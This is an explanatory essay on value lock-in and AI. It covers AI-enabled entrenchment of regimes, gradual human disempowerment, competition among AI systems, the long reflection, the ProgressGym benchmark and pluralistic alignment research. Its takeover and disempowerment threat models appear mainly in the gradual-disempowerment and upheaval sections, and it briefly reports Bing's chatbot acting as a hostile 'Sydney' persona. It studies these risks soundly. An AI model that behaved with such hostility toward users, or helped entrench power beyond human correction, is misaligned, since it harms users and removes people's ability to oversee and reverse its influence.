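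One general argument for eventual lock-in is that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will probably enter one in the end. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99 per cent after 5,000. This assumes that the society cannot leave the stable state. If it leaves at the same rate as it enters, it will spend half its time outside. The argument therefore depends on how well the institution's defences work.

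### Immortal rulers and designed successors

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds ways for values to persist that don't require a constitution. One is immortality. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AI to imitate it, he could have lived on indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Longer life alone might not extend a dictator's rule by much. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. This suggests that rivals and revolts usually remove dictators before old age does. In MacAskill's example, the loyal copies protect Stalin from a coup. The copies would start out identical, but Hanson's doubt applies to them too, because they would have different experiences and might come to want different things.

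Designed successors could preserve values even if every ruler died. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences people choose, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to watch a population designed to approve of the regime. The same technology could slow moral change in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation replaces them, and moral progress may partly work the same way. If parents gave their children the prevailing moral views, each generation would start with the previous one's views. This would remove the way out that new generations provide in the DeepMind model of personal assistants.

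People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could choose to become certain of a doctrine, so that no evidence could change their mind, and a party member could do the same to prove loyalty. Social pressure could spread such choices to people who are not extremists. This could lock in values for a very long time if those people also kept power that long.

None of these technologies has to be perfect at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders use ten secure years to arrange another twenty, and those twenty to arrange another forty. Suppose a government's first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the government always has a 90 per cent chance of surviving its current term. It has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, which would last more than 10,000 years in total, compared with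 a century if every term lasted ten years. It has a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty terms, or more than ten million years. If the 10 per cent risk of falling also halves with each new term, the chance that the government never falls is about 81 per cent.

The conclusion of this example depends almost entirely on the doubling, for which there is little evidence. MacAskill describes many rulers who purged their opponents, from the medieval crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's Great Terror. These cases show that rulers often try to entrench themselves, but not that success in one decade secures the next two. Past governments also lacked the technology that is supposed to make this possible.

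MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. A one in three chance that this century settles the future's value completely, with no effect otherwise, would produce such a fall. So would a certain but partial narrowing in which the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) fell from 10 to about 8.2. The estimate is MacAskill's own judgement and does not come from a model.

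### What AI already does for governments

Facial recognition in China offers the best evidence so far on whether AI helps a government stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with government purchases of the technology. The data covered 9,267 incidents and nearly three million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After an incident, local police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras.

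It is harder to show that these purchases reduced later unrest, because the places that bought the most were also the most prone to it. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by studying weather that makes protest more likely whatever the local politics. This weather had less effect in places whose police already had more AI. AI bought by other public bodies did not weaken the effect of the weather, which suggests that the police systems were responsible.

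The police also hired fewer staff afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small step towards the condition Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider most important, a state that no longer depends on people who might refuse orders. Two years after a first contract linked to unrest, the companies were producing about 49 per cent more software, including commercial products, and were three times as likely to begin exporting. By buying tools for control, the government therefore helped to fund better technology, some of which it could use for the same purpose.

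Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability is not mainly due to AI "(yet)". Their study covers less than a decade and measures protest rather than belief. People who stop protesting may dislike the government as much as before. This is evidence that AI can help entrench a regime, but not that it can keep a population's values from changing.

AI could also entrench laws by making them impossible to break. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law*, distinguishes surveillance, which catches offenders, from "technoregulation", which builds the rule into the environment. A speed camera is surveillance, and a speed bump is technoregulation. Software that stops drones from flying near airports gives the operator no way to break the rule. There is also no police officer to use discretion and no court case in which a judge could reconsider the rule.

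Custers compares law to a species that needs genetic variation to adapt. People who break a rule can show that it has become unfair, and their cases give courts a reason to reinterpret it. Perfect enforcement would remove this evidence. Similarly, the agent in the two-option example could not discover that it was wrong about an option it never tried. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Guenther considers the more ambitious hope that AI could also write laws so precise that each has a single correct answer in every case. If such laws were also perfectly enforced, judges and protesters would have little role.

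The comparison with evolution has limits. Most lawbreaking is not a protest, and legislators learn little from a burglary about whether property law is fair. Laws also change without disobedience. Custers notes that the European Union and its predecessor have adopted more than 100,000 legislative acts since 1957. Perfect enforcement would do the most harm where the people a law harms cannot vote. Enslaved people in the United States could not petition for repeal on equal terms, but some could escape, and their testimony helped to turn northern opinion against slavery. If the state had been able to prevent every escape, many of them could not have testified.

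Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could make itself safe from revolution and still let people change its rules by voting. But a government might not keep such an arrangement once it no longer needed its citizens.

### Would AI unsettle more than it freezes?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to transform existing institutions rather than preserve them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Cultures need people to carry them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear.

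If AI systems do most of the work, governments will depend less on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their people. With automated police and soldiers, a government would also have less reason to fear a revolt or a refusal to obey orders. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and countries that keep people in charge may be outcompeted by those that don't.

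Obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. It could regulate AI's influence on culture, but that would give it more power over what people believe.

Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to change faster as AI systems produce and spread more of it, leaving people less time to develop resistance to harmful ideas. They give an early example of machines helping to reproduce a cultural pattern. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotional and hostile character called Sydney. The behaviour did little harm, but it spread without anyone planning it. Users published the conversations, the text entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting.

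Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could be irreversible. Values might still keep changing, which is nearly the opposite of stagnation, but people could no longer correct a change they regretted. MacAskill's emphasis on values over rulers fits this case poorly because no doctrine would be fixed.

The forecast is uncertain. Jedlička points out that accounts of this kind assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt. People may also keep control through ownership and law even if they no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues discuss such a case, in which people remain rich but lose relative influence. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, which is some evidence that it can't be stopped, but not proof.

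Philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that good values could lose out to competitors even if people aligned AI perfectly. *Can goodness compete?* (Carlsmith, 2025), a talk, starts from the observation that power wins competitions, and that power is not the same as goodness. Suppose two groups begin with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on leisure, art and care for the weak and grows by 4.5 per cent. The second group has 38 per cent of the total resources after a century and less than 1 per cent after 1,000 years.

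Carlsmith separates two reasons why good values might lose. The first is competition like an arms race, where everyone could gain from an agreement to have fewer weapons. The second is that some agents might want growth for its own sake. He calls them "locust-like" because they would burn through resources as fast as possible in order to expand. Others would have nothing to offer them in exchange for slowing down, so the only protection might be to stop anyone from creating such agents or to keep them weak, which could require very intrusive control.

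The slower-growing group might keep what it has if attack is much harder than defence. Its share of total resources would shrink, but its resources would still grow. MacAskill thinks defence might have this advantage between star systems, in which case the first groups to settle space could hold their territory indefinitely, whether their values were good or bad.

Competition may also favour some things people care about. Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of another talk, asks how human values might survive among many competing AI systems. A commenter on the LessWrong version reads parts of the talk as suggesting that competition might favour friendship, curiosity and even democracy. The commenter disagrees, partly because an AI that gained more computer chips could run more copies of itself instead of cooperating with others. Human cooperation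 is weak evidence about whether AIs would cooperate, since humans have never been able to copy themselves.

Hanson notes that even unrestricted competition might eventually lock in values, because in a stable environment it could select the fittest ones and make them universal. But he expects values to converge much faster if central authorities regulate competition, and warns that the powers needed for MacAskill's long period of moral reflection could themselves cause lock-in. Carlsmith sees the same danger in controlling locust-like agents, but thinks the best futures would probably need some control of this kind. Hanson and Carlsmith disagree mainly about which risk is greater, and nobody has evidence from a world in which machines compete without human labour.

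### Upheaval may come first

Rapid change could lead to lock-in, so predicting one does not rule out the other. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, an observer who saw only the early changes in the lead could not tell that one technology was about to win permanently.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the past century at ten times its actual speed, with the Manhattan Project starting three months before the bombing of Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. People would still think at their usual speed, and parliaments and courts would still need time to meet. Decisions about new weapons, the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space could come so quickly that early choices became hard to reverse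 before anyone had examined them properly.

Turmoil would also give leaders a motive to seek stability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that people who wanted only to stay safe and keep their power for the rest of their lives might have to make society much more stable. They might constantly monitor important AI systems and enforce international agreements centrally. Much of the effort would come at the start, so extending the arrangement from decades to centuries could take little extra effort. An emergency measure could therefore become the first term in MacAskill's doubling sequence, even if the people who introduced it had no interest in the distant future.

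Gradual disempowerment could make it easier for emergency powers to become permanent. Protests, strikes and refusals to obey are ordinary ways to undo such powers, and they work because governments need people. If governments stopped needing people during a period of upheaval, citizens might no longer be able to reverse a measure they had accepted as temporary.

The sequence is possible but not inevitable. Upheaval can also break up the powers that would be needed to end it. A first victor may lack the skill or time to make its values last. The state of Qin ended the Warring States period by conquering its rivals in 221 BC, but its dynasty fell within about fifteen years, and later rulers made Confucian teaching the official doctrine. Several well-defended powers might also survive the transition, each with its own values, as Schliesser's argument about political division would suggest.

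If upheaval does come first, the values that become fixed could be those of whichever group was strongest when the change slowed down, or a compromise that leaders made in a hurry, rather than those most people hold today. AI systems that hold users to their old opinions would affect this outcome only if their influence lasted through the turmoil. The values built into military, police and administrative AI could matter much more, because those systems would determine which orders were carried out.

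## Can deliberate exploration keep values open to change?

Deliberate exploration can keep values open to change, mainly through limited trials that people are free to leave or end. More ambitious proposals would hold back irreversible change worldwide while people thought about their values, but an authority strong enough to do that could also stop those values from changing.

Exploration requires sacrifices now and helps later only if someone learns from it. The agent in the two-option example stopped trying option B, so it never discovered that B was better. A society that wants to avoid this mistake has to decide what to vary, how to judge the results, and who should bear the losses when a trial fails.

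### From Mill to a morally exploratory world

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued for what philosophers now call experiments in living. He reasoned that because people are fallible, it is useful to have different ways of life as well as different opinions. He thought people find out what a way of life is worth by letting those who are willing try it, provided they don't injure others.

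MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* extends this idea from individuals to whole societies. He wants a "morally exploratory" world that keeps many moral views and political systems going, so that better ones can spread. According to *Reason*, he likens this to Mill's case for open competition between ideas. The proposals differ in what they vary and in who bears the consequences of mistakes.

| Proposal | What varies | How people would judge success | Who bears the cost of failure |
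|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Opinions and arguments | Whether a view persuades people who have heard the objections | People harmed by false or hostile ideas |
| Cultural diversity | Customs and upbringing | Whether members stay and outsiders copy them | Mostly children, who did not choose |
| Free migration | Which society a person lives in | Whether more people arrive than leave | Migrants who choose badly, and people who cannot move |
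| Political experiments | Laws in one region or country | Comparison with similar places | Local voters, who can repeal the law |
| Charter cities | A whole system of government | Income, health and residents' satisfaction | Residents |
| The long reflection | Ideas, while irreversible steps wait | Broad agreement after long debate | People who would have gained from the delayed steps |

None of these tests measures moral worth directly. A city that paid well but persecuted a minority could keep attracting migrants from the majority. MacAskill accepts, in a passage quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that a society isn't morally superior because it grows faster or has more children. He wants better views to win through reason, reflection and empathy. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far. The history of abolition partly supports him, since many Britons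 accepted the case against slavery well before they acted on it.

### Cities as laboratories

A charter city is a new city with different laws from the country around it. MacAskill suggests there could be Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist charter cities, among others, to find out which makes the best society. His example of a successful trial is Shenzhen, where the Chinese government allowed more liberal economic policies from 1979. Average income there grew two-hundredfold in forty years.

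In Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism*, the reviewer Matt Johnson objects that cities are full of real people, and few of them would vote to become subjects of an anarchist experiment. Political scientists can already compare many past and present societies. Johnson also doubts that Shenzhen was much of an experiment, because similar market reforms had already worked in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

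Shenzhen is weak evidence about testing values, because supporters and opponents of markets both wanted higher incomes and so could agree on what counted as success. A city founded on a new moral outlook would have no such agreed measure, because people who grew up there would tend to judge it by its own standards. But comparing existing societies has limits too. A scholar who surveyed the states of 1700 could not have learned how a country fares when women vote, because no country had tried it.

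Cities may not volunteer for a trial even when it would benefit society as a whole. Suppose one trial in twenty succeeds. If it succeeds, a hundred cities can copy it and each gains 5 points. If it fails, the city that tried it loses 10 points. Society as a whole expects to gain 0.05 × 500 − 0.95 × 10 = 15.5 points from each trial, but the city that runs it expects to lose, since 0.05 × 5 − 0.95 × 10 = −9.25 points. The other cities would therefore have to compensate it. Otherwise, trials will happen mostly where rulers can impose them on people who have no say.

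Schliesser (2023) also objects, in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, that a movement that promotes exploration without people's consent can expect indignation and political resistance. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who holds that people's basic interest is in not being forced to help pursue ends they find repugnant. Accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating closed-minded and cautious people as well as adventurous ones. Schliesser notes that MacAskill's book seems never to use the word "conscience", although its hero is Benjamin Lay, a Quaker whose conscience drove him to campaign against slavery.

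Mill's version largely avoids this objection because it requires only that people be allowed to experiment. Those who refuse to take part also help those who do, because they preserve older ways of life that a society can compare with the new ones and may want to return to. An exploratory world would lose both benefits if it pressed everyone to explore.

### The lock-in paradox

Experiments need protection from governments and majorities that want to stop them. Johnson notes that the First Amendment has protected free expression in the United States for over 230 years, and thinks democracy is not entrenched enough. MacAskill allows for such entrenchment in his lock-in paradox, which holds that preventing a thorough lock-in requires a limited one.

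An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a party that wants to abolish elections has a 2 per cent chance of winning each one. If one victory is enough, the chance that elections survive fifty rounds is 0.98^50, or 36 per cent. If the constitution requires the party to win twice in a row, and each result is independent, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. But a party in power can tilt the next election. If a first victory gives it an even chance of a second, elections have only a 61 per cent chance of surviving. An entrenched rule therefore protects openness much better if the government also cannot control the courts, the press or electoral officials.

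Entrenching openness is not neutral. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's book, points out that openness and flexibility are themselves contested values, which later generations may regret inheriting. The reviewer still considers an open society the most prudent choice. An open society can at least debate whether to become less open, while a closed one may not allow debate about becoming more open.

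The paradox is more troubling when the entrenched institution has to restrain entire countries. MacAskill fears that without limits, the ideologies that produce the most military power will suppress the rest. He considers international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. A body would have to be stronger than a great power to enforce such a rule on it. Hanson objects that MacAskill never considers whether his regulators could make values permanent.

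Schliesser suggests a better direction, which is to study the practices and institutions that prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity. For example, Europe's competing states had no common ruler, and a writer banned in one country could often publish in another. Schliesser argues that this kind of pluralism need not depend on constant war. It also needs no single guardian, although rivals may be unable to agree on rules for technologies that threaten them all.

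### The long reflection and its critics

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level. They then take time to work out what they really want, a stage Ord calls the long reflection. They wait until the third stage to take bold steps that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology. Ord suggests the long reflection might last for centuries or more, and MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years.

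Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argues that ordinary change would make a long reflection impossible without a world government. Many small choices, each easy to reverse, add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. For example, as cars spread, cities grew around roads and people chose homes and jobs to match. Ord wants only the binding rules needed to prevent catastrophes, but Hanson replies that preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

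He also doubts that the pause would end. People would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision. If twenty blocs must all agree, and each does so independently with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of consensus is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent. If a few generations of stability reduce each bloc's probability to 50 per cent, the chance falls to about one in a million. Values could therefore stay frozen even if no tyrant imposed this and nobody intended it.

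Participants in an online discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, defend a looser version that would allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. One reply is that almost anything except extinction could be reversed with enough effort, so the rule would forbid very little. Another participant doubts that people would obey a stricter rule, arguing that if scientists could stop ageing, few people would accept a ban on living past 120 that lasted thousands of years while philosophers considered the matter.

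The stages are also hard to separate. The reference entry *Long reflection* notes that reducing the risk of catastrophe and keeping moral options open often conflict. A world government might make everyone safer but settle many of the questions people were supposed to consider during the reflection.

Reflection alone may not produce much knowledge either. Felix Stocker, a critic whom Hanson quotes, doubts that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. Mill's argument supports this doubt, since people can learn through debate that a principle is inconsistent, but not what it is like to live by it.

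*The Long (Self-)Correction* describes a less demanding alternative. It is hopeful because people have slowly corrected some of their errors without fully understanding how, and it recommends preserving the conditions that allow this and giving nobody the power to disrupt it permanently. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, now treats the long reflection as only one possible form of "viatopia", a state from which society can steer towards a very good future without knowing in advance what that would be. In such a state, the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. This is easier to reconcile with ordinary change than a long pause, but it leaves open who would maintain those conditions.

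### Commitments that expire

One way to avoid arrangements that nobody can end is to make them end automatically. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that every major new law or institution expire after a set period, perhaps twenty years, unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson suggested a similar limit of 19 years to James Madison because he thought no generation had the right to bind the next.

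When a commitment has an expiry date, a veto can end it rather than keep it in place. If continuing the pause required agreement from all of the same twenty blocs, each 90 per cent likely to agree, it would have only a 12 per cent chance of surviving its first review. A useful treaty under the same rule would be just as likely to lapse. Forethought therefore recommends temporary commitments mainly for questions nobody can yet answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space.

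Its main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The member countries began with interim agreements. After five years they started to negotiate permanent ones, which came into force four years later. The temporary terms made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. Intelsat is encouraging, but its members had good reason to reach a new agreement because they wanted a working satellite network.

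Sunset clauses in national law, which Williams also recommends, have had mixed results. The US Congress gave sixteen surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the other two before they lapsed in 2020. Congress let its ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004. The British army has depended on Parliament's regular consent since 1689, and no modern Parliament has seriously considered refusing.

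These few cases cannot show how often sunset clauses lead to a real review, but they suggest that a clause matters most when legislators could accept either result. Where a lapse would be intolerable, as with an army, renewal is almost automatic. A treaty that kept dangerous AI under control would probably be closer to the army case than to the weapons ban.

If AI compressed a century of technological progress into ten years, a law set to expire after twenty years would have to last through two centuries' worth of change. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after computers have performed a certain amount of computation. That would tie reviews to the pace of AI activity, but somebody would have to measure the computation honestly.

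In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) applies the idea to the long reflection. The country that leads in AI might pause development for a month, then decide whether to pause for another. Or it might invite every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution, and the delegates could adopt a temporary one that lasts a year. Each extension would depend on what people had learned so far. People would also agree to a month of reflection much more easily than to a century of it.

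Jacob Watts, commenting on the proposal, points out that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could itself slide gradually into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. This resembles MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government uses each secure term to arrange a longer one. The difference lies mainly in who decides on renewal, and delegates who vote to extend their own mandate have a stake in the result. The safeguard would be stronger if a separate body had to approve each extension, and if a refusal returned power to the governments that had called the convention.

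### Teaching AI from past moral change

Developers could also try to build exploration into AI. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose "progress alignment", in which AI learns how moral views changed in the past so that it doesn't fix present ones in place. They collected about 1.83 million documents dating from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English. For each of nine centuries, they trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on that century's texts, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past.

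The researchers measured each model's values with 5,104 questions and condensed its answers into 19 numbers. In one question, a student who has missed an assignment can accept the consequences or invent a family tragedy to get another chance. Two models score close to 1 for similarity if their 19 numbers form nearly the same pattern.

The researchers then set three tasks. In the first, an AI sees the preferences of each century in turn and has to follow them. In the second, it sees the same preferences but scores higher for resembling later centuries. In the third, the AI's answers also influence the simulated people, and the score depends on how closely those people come to resemble later centuries.

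Some methods realign the AI to current preferences each century, much like the assistants that keep learning in the model by Tomašev and colleagues. Others forecast future preferences and align the AI to those.

| Task | Maximum score | Best method that follows | Best method that forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow current values | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Predict later values | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
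| Change together with people | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Forecasting brought no gain on the prediction task, where it should have helped most, and a gain of less than 1 per cent on the third task. It did better in some other comparisons. With the standard form of training on human feedback, the more complex forecast scored 29.5 on the prediction task, against 23.3 for the best method that followed. Qiu and colleagues think this method was more stable, since repeated training sometimes left models unable to follow instructions. They call all the results exploratory.

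The historical models may be too modern for a fair test, because Llama 3 had already been trained on recent text. The researchers acknowledge that their versions reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. When they asked the thirteenth-century model about God and the king, the answer was that "in many monarchies" people consider the king appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern description of medieval belief than the view of someone who held it. If the models for all nine centuries have similar values, following and forecasting will score about the same.

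The third task is also a weak test of lock-in. At every step, the researchers trained the simulated people on the next century's answers, which moved them toward that century's views regardless of what the AI did. In the published pseudocode, the AI learns from the original historical models rather than from the simulated people it has influenced, so its influence on them never feeds back into its own training.

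### Does a forecast of values explore anything?

The forecasting rules extend past answers along a line or a curve. Let +1 stand for one answer to a moral question and −1 for the opposite. The simpler rule predicts the next century as twice the latest answer minus the one before. The more complex rule looks two centuries ahead:

6 × latest − 8 × previous + 3 × the one before that

A larger number means a stronger predicted preference, although the training limits how much weight any answer can have.

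| Answers in the last three centuries | Straight line, one century ahead | Curve, two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +3 | +11 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | −5 |
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 |

If −1 means accepting slavery, the first row describes a society that has never questioned it, and both rules predict that it never will. In the third row, the society has rejected slavery for two centuries. The curve extends the levelling off into a reversal and predicts a strong return to slavery. These figures use the theorem in the paper's appendix. The definition in the main text makes each rule one degree simpler, which would remove the reversal but leave the first row unchanged.

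Methods of this kind forecast values rather than explore them. An agent that explores tries option B and observes the result, whereas testing a forecast shows only whether people later agreed with it. Qiu and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that new moral concepts seem to have driven much of past progress and that extending existing trends cannot easily produce such concepts. They suggest that AI might help with moral philosophy instead.

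Their scoring also treats later values as better. The researchers describe their approach as value-neutral because they do not say in advance which direction progress should take. But if a later century had restored slavery, an AI that anticipated the change would have outscored one that resisted it. Levy's objection that time does not reveal what is right applies fully here. A trusted forecast could also bring about the change it predicts, if millions of people took advice from an AI that already held the predicted values.

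Later work has addressed related problems more than the benchmark itself. Keswani and colleagues, who found that people often change their answers to the same moral case, ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI should follow. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that retraining an AI more often isn't enough, because the process must also be able to revise the framework in which people and machines understand values. In the slavery example, that would mean adding a question nobody had asked, as well as updating the answers to old ones. Whoever controls such a process would also have more influence than someone who only updates the answers.

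### What people can and cannot undo

Trials are easiest to undo when the old arrangement still exists somewhere else. A legislature can repeal a law, and a developer can restore an earlier version of a model if it has kept a copy. Neither fully restores the past, because children who grew up under a failed law do not get those years back, and people keep the opinions that a withdrawn chatbot gave them. But other regions and models still offer alternatives, so society as a whole can change course.

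A trial becomes much harder to end when it gives people a claim against ending it. The residents of a charter city buy homes and start businesses, and after a generation many of them have known no other system. Closing the city then harms people who never agreed to the experiment. A worldwide trial is harder still to reverse, because no society outside it has preserved the alternative. This also applies to a worldwide pause, even one meant to keep options open.

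Forethought most wants temporary rules for AI rights and space settlement, but decisions about these are among the hardest to reverse. A law could grant AI systems rights for twenty years, but if those systems have moral status, letting the law lapse might wrong a vast number of beings. A permit to settle another star system could also expire, but by then the settlers might be too far away to recall. Such decisions therefore have to be reviewed before anyone acts on them. Forethought suggests, for example, that new space laws could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system.

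## Does building AI for many values prevent lock-in?

Building AI for many values makes it less likely that one outlook will crowd out the rest, but it keeps values open to change only if small minorities can still persuade others and someone besides the developer can get the rules changed. This approach, called pluralistic alignment, means designing AI to represent or serve many differing values instead of one averaged set. It could provide the variety needed for exploration, but a system can also copy today's disagreements so faithfully that it preserves them.

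### One question, three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or large parts of the population accept it, though designers may exclude some answers for safety. A steerable model answers from whatever viewpoint someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

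Suppose people are asked "Is it wrong to eat meat?" and 60 per cent say no, 25 per cent say only if the animal suffered, and 15 per cent say always.

| Kind of pluralism | What the user gets | Who hears the 15 per cent's view | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | One reply with all three answers and the reasons for them | Everyone who asks | False balance between strong and weak views |
| Steerable | An argument that eating meat is wrong, if the user asks for an animal-rights view | People who request it | Stereotypes of the group whose view it is |
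| Distributional | A single answer, which is "no" 60 times in 100 | 15 users in 100 | Common views dominate even if they are harmful |

All three kinds depend on people to decide which answers are reasonable, which viewpoints to allow or which population to copy. Sorensen and colleagues don't recommend one kind for every purpose, and they note that a single model may not be able to satisfy all three.

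A model can also match the opinions of a whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions is wrong about both, but still correctly predicts that half of all people prefer A.

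### Does standard training narrow the spread?

A language model that has only learned to predict text tends to give each answer about as often as that answer appears in its training text. Later training on human feedback favours typical answers, as described earlier.

Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers before and after this later training with survey answers from the United States, Japan and Germany, and with people's answers to a set of personality questions. Their measure of distance is 0 when two sets of answers have identical proportions. The distance grew in 23 of 24 comparisons. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart, so the finished chatbot's answers were twice as far from the American answers as the Japanese answers were.

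The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta on seven sets of questions. The chatbot versions matched the target proportions less well than the originals in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the exception involved random draws from an urn, not human opinion. The researchers also tested steering by showing each model some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and asking it to predict another. Gemma's chatbot version was right 40.4 per cent of the time, almost as often as the original (42.1 per cent). But it was overconfident, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 22 percentage points on average, compared with less than 2 for the original.

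Developers can repair much of this. The *Spectrum Tuning* method trains a model on tasks with many valid answers, such as predicting what different people said in a survey, so that it spreads its predictions across those answers. The resulting models matched the target proportions better than the originals in 10 of 21 comparisons and equally well in another 10. They were generally worse than ordinary chatbots on standard tests with one correct answer.

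*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more favourable account of ordinary training. It attributes most of the apparent loss of variety to the removal of unhelpful answers and to longer replies that combine several views. If so, training replaces some of the variety between answers with variety within them, but the answers still omit many views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the range of viewpoints eight models covered, using 60 questions and 1,208 participants representative of the US population. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 is full coverage.

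An AI model can mention the topics people raise without representing their views on them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared reviews written by people and by models. When given a range of personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98 per cent of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models covered far fewer of the reviewers' overall perspectives.

The range of political views a model will present also varies between generations. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that combine free markets with social liberalism. But the range Meta's Llama would present grew steadily from version 2 to version 4. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to present several viewpoints in one reply.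 Narrow answers are therefore partly the developers' choice.

### People can only choose from what they see

Narrow answers also limit what developers can learn about people, because raters usually choose among at most four replies, all written by models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If only 5 per cent of the model's replies mention faith, the chance that a set of four includes one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 per cent. In the other sets, people who wanted a faith-based reply can only pick the secular one they mind least, and developers train the next model on that choice.

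To see how much people differ, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four replies to each. The researchers selected three of the replies to represent the two ends and the middle of a known dimension of values. The fourth was a standard reply from Llama. The main analysis covered two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression.

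The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 per cent of people had preferences within the models' combined range. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values.

The 41 per cent figure needs careful interpretation. GPT-4o classified the models' replies by the direction they leaned, so a slight secular lean in every reply would count as a strong overall preference. Many participants were also close to the middle. But only 15 per cent of sets of four ordinary samples contained a traditional reply, which the classification method cannot easily explain.

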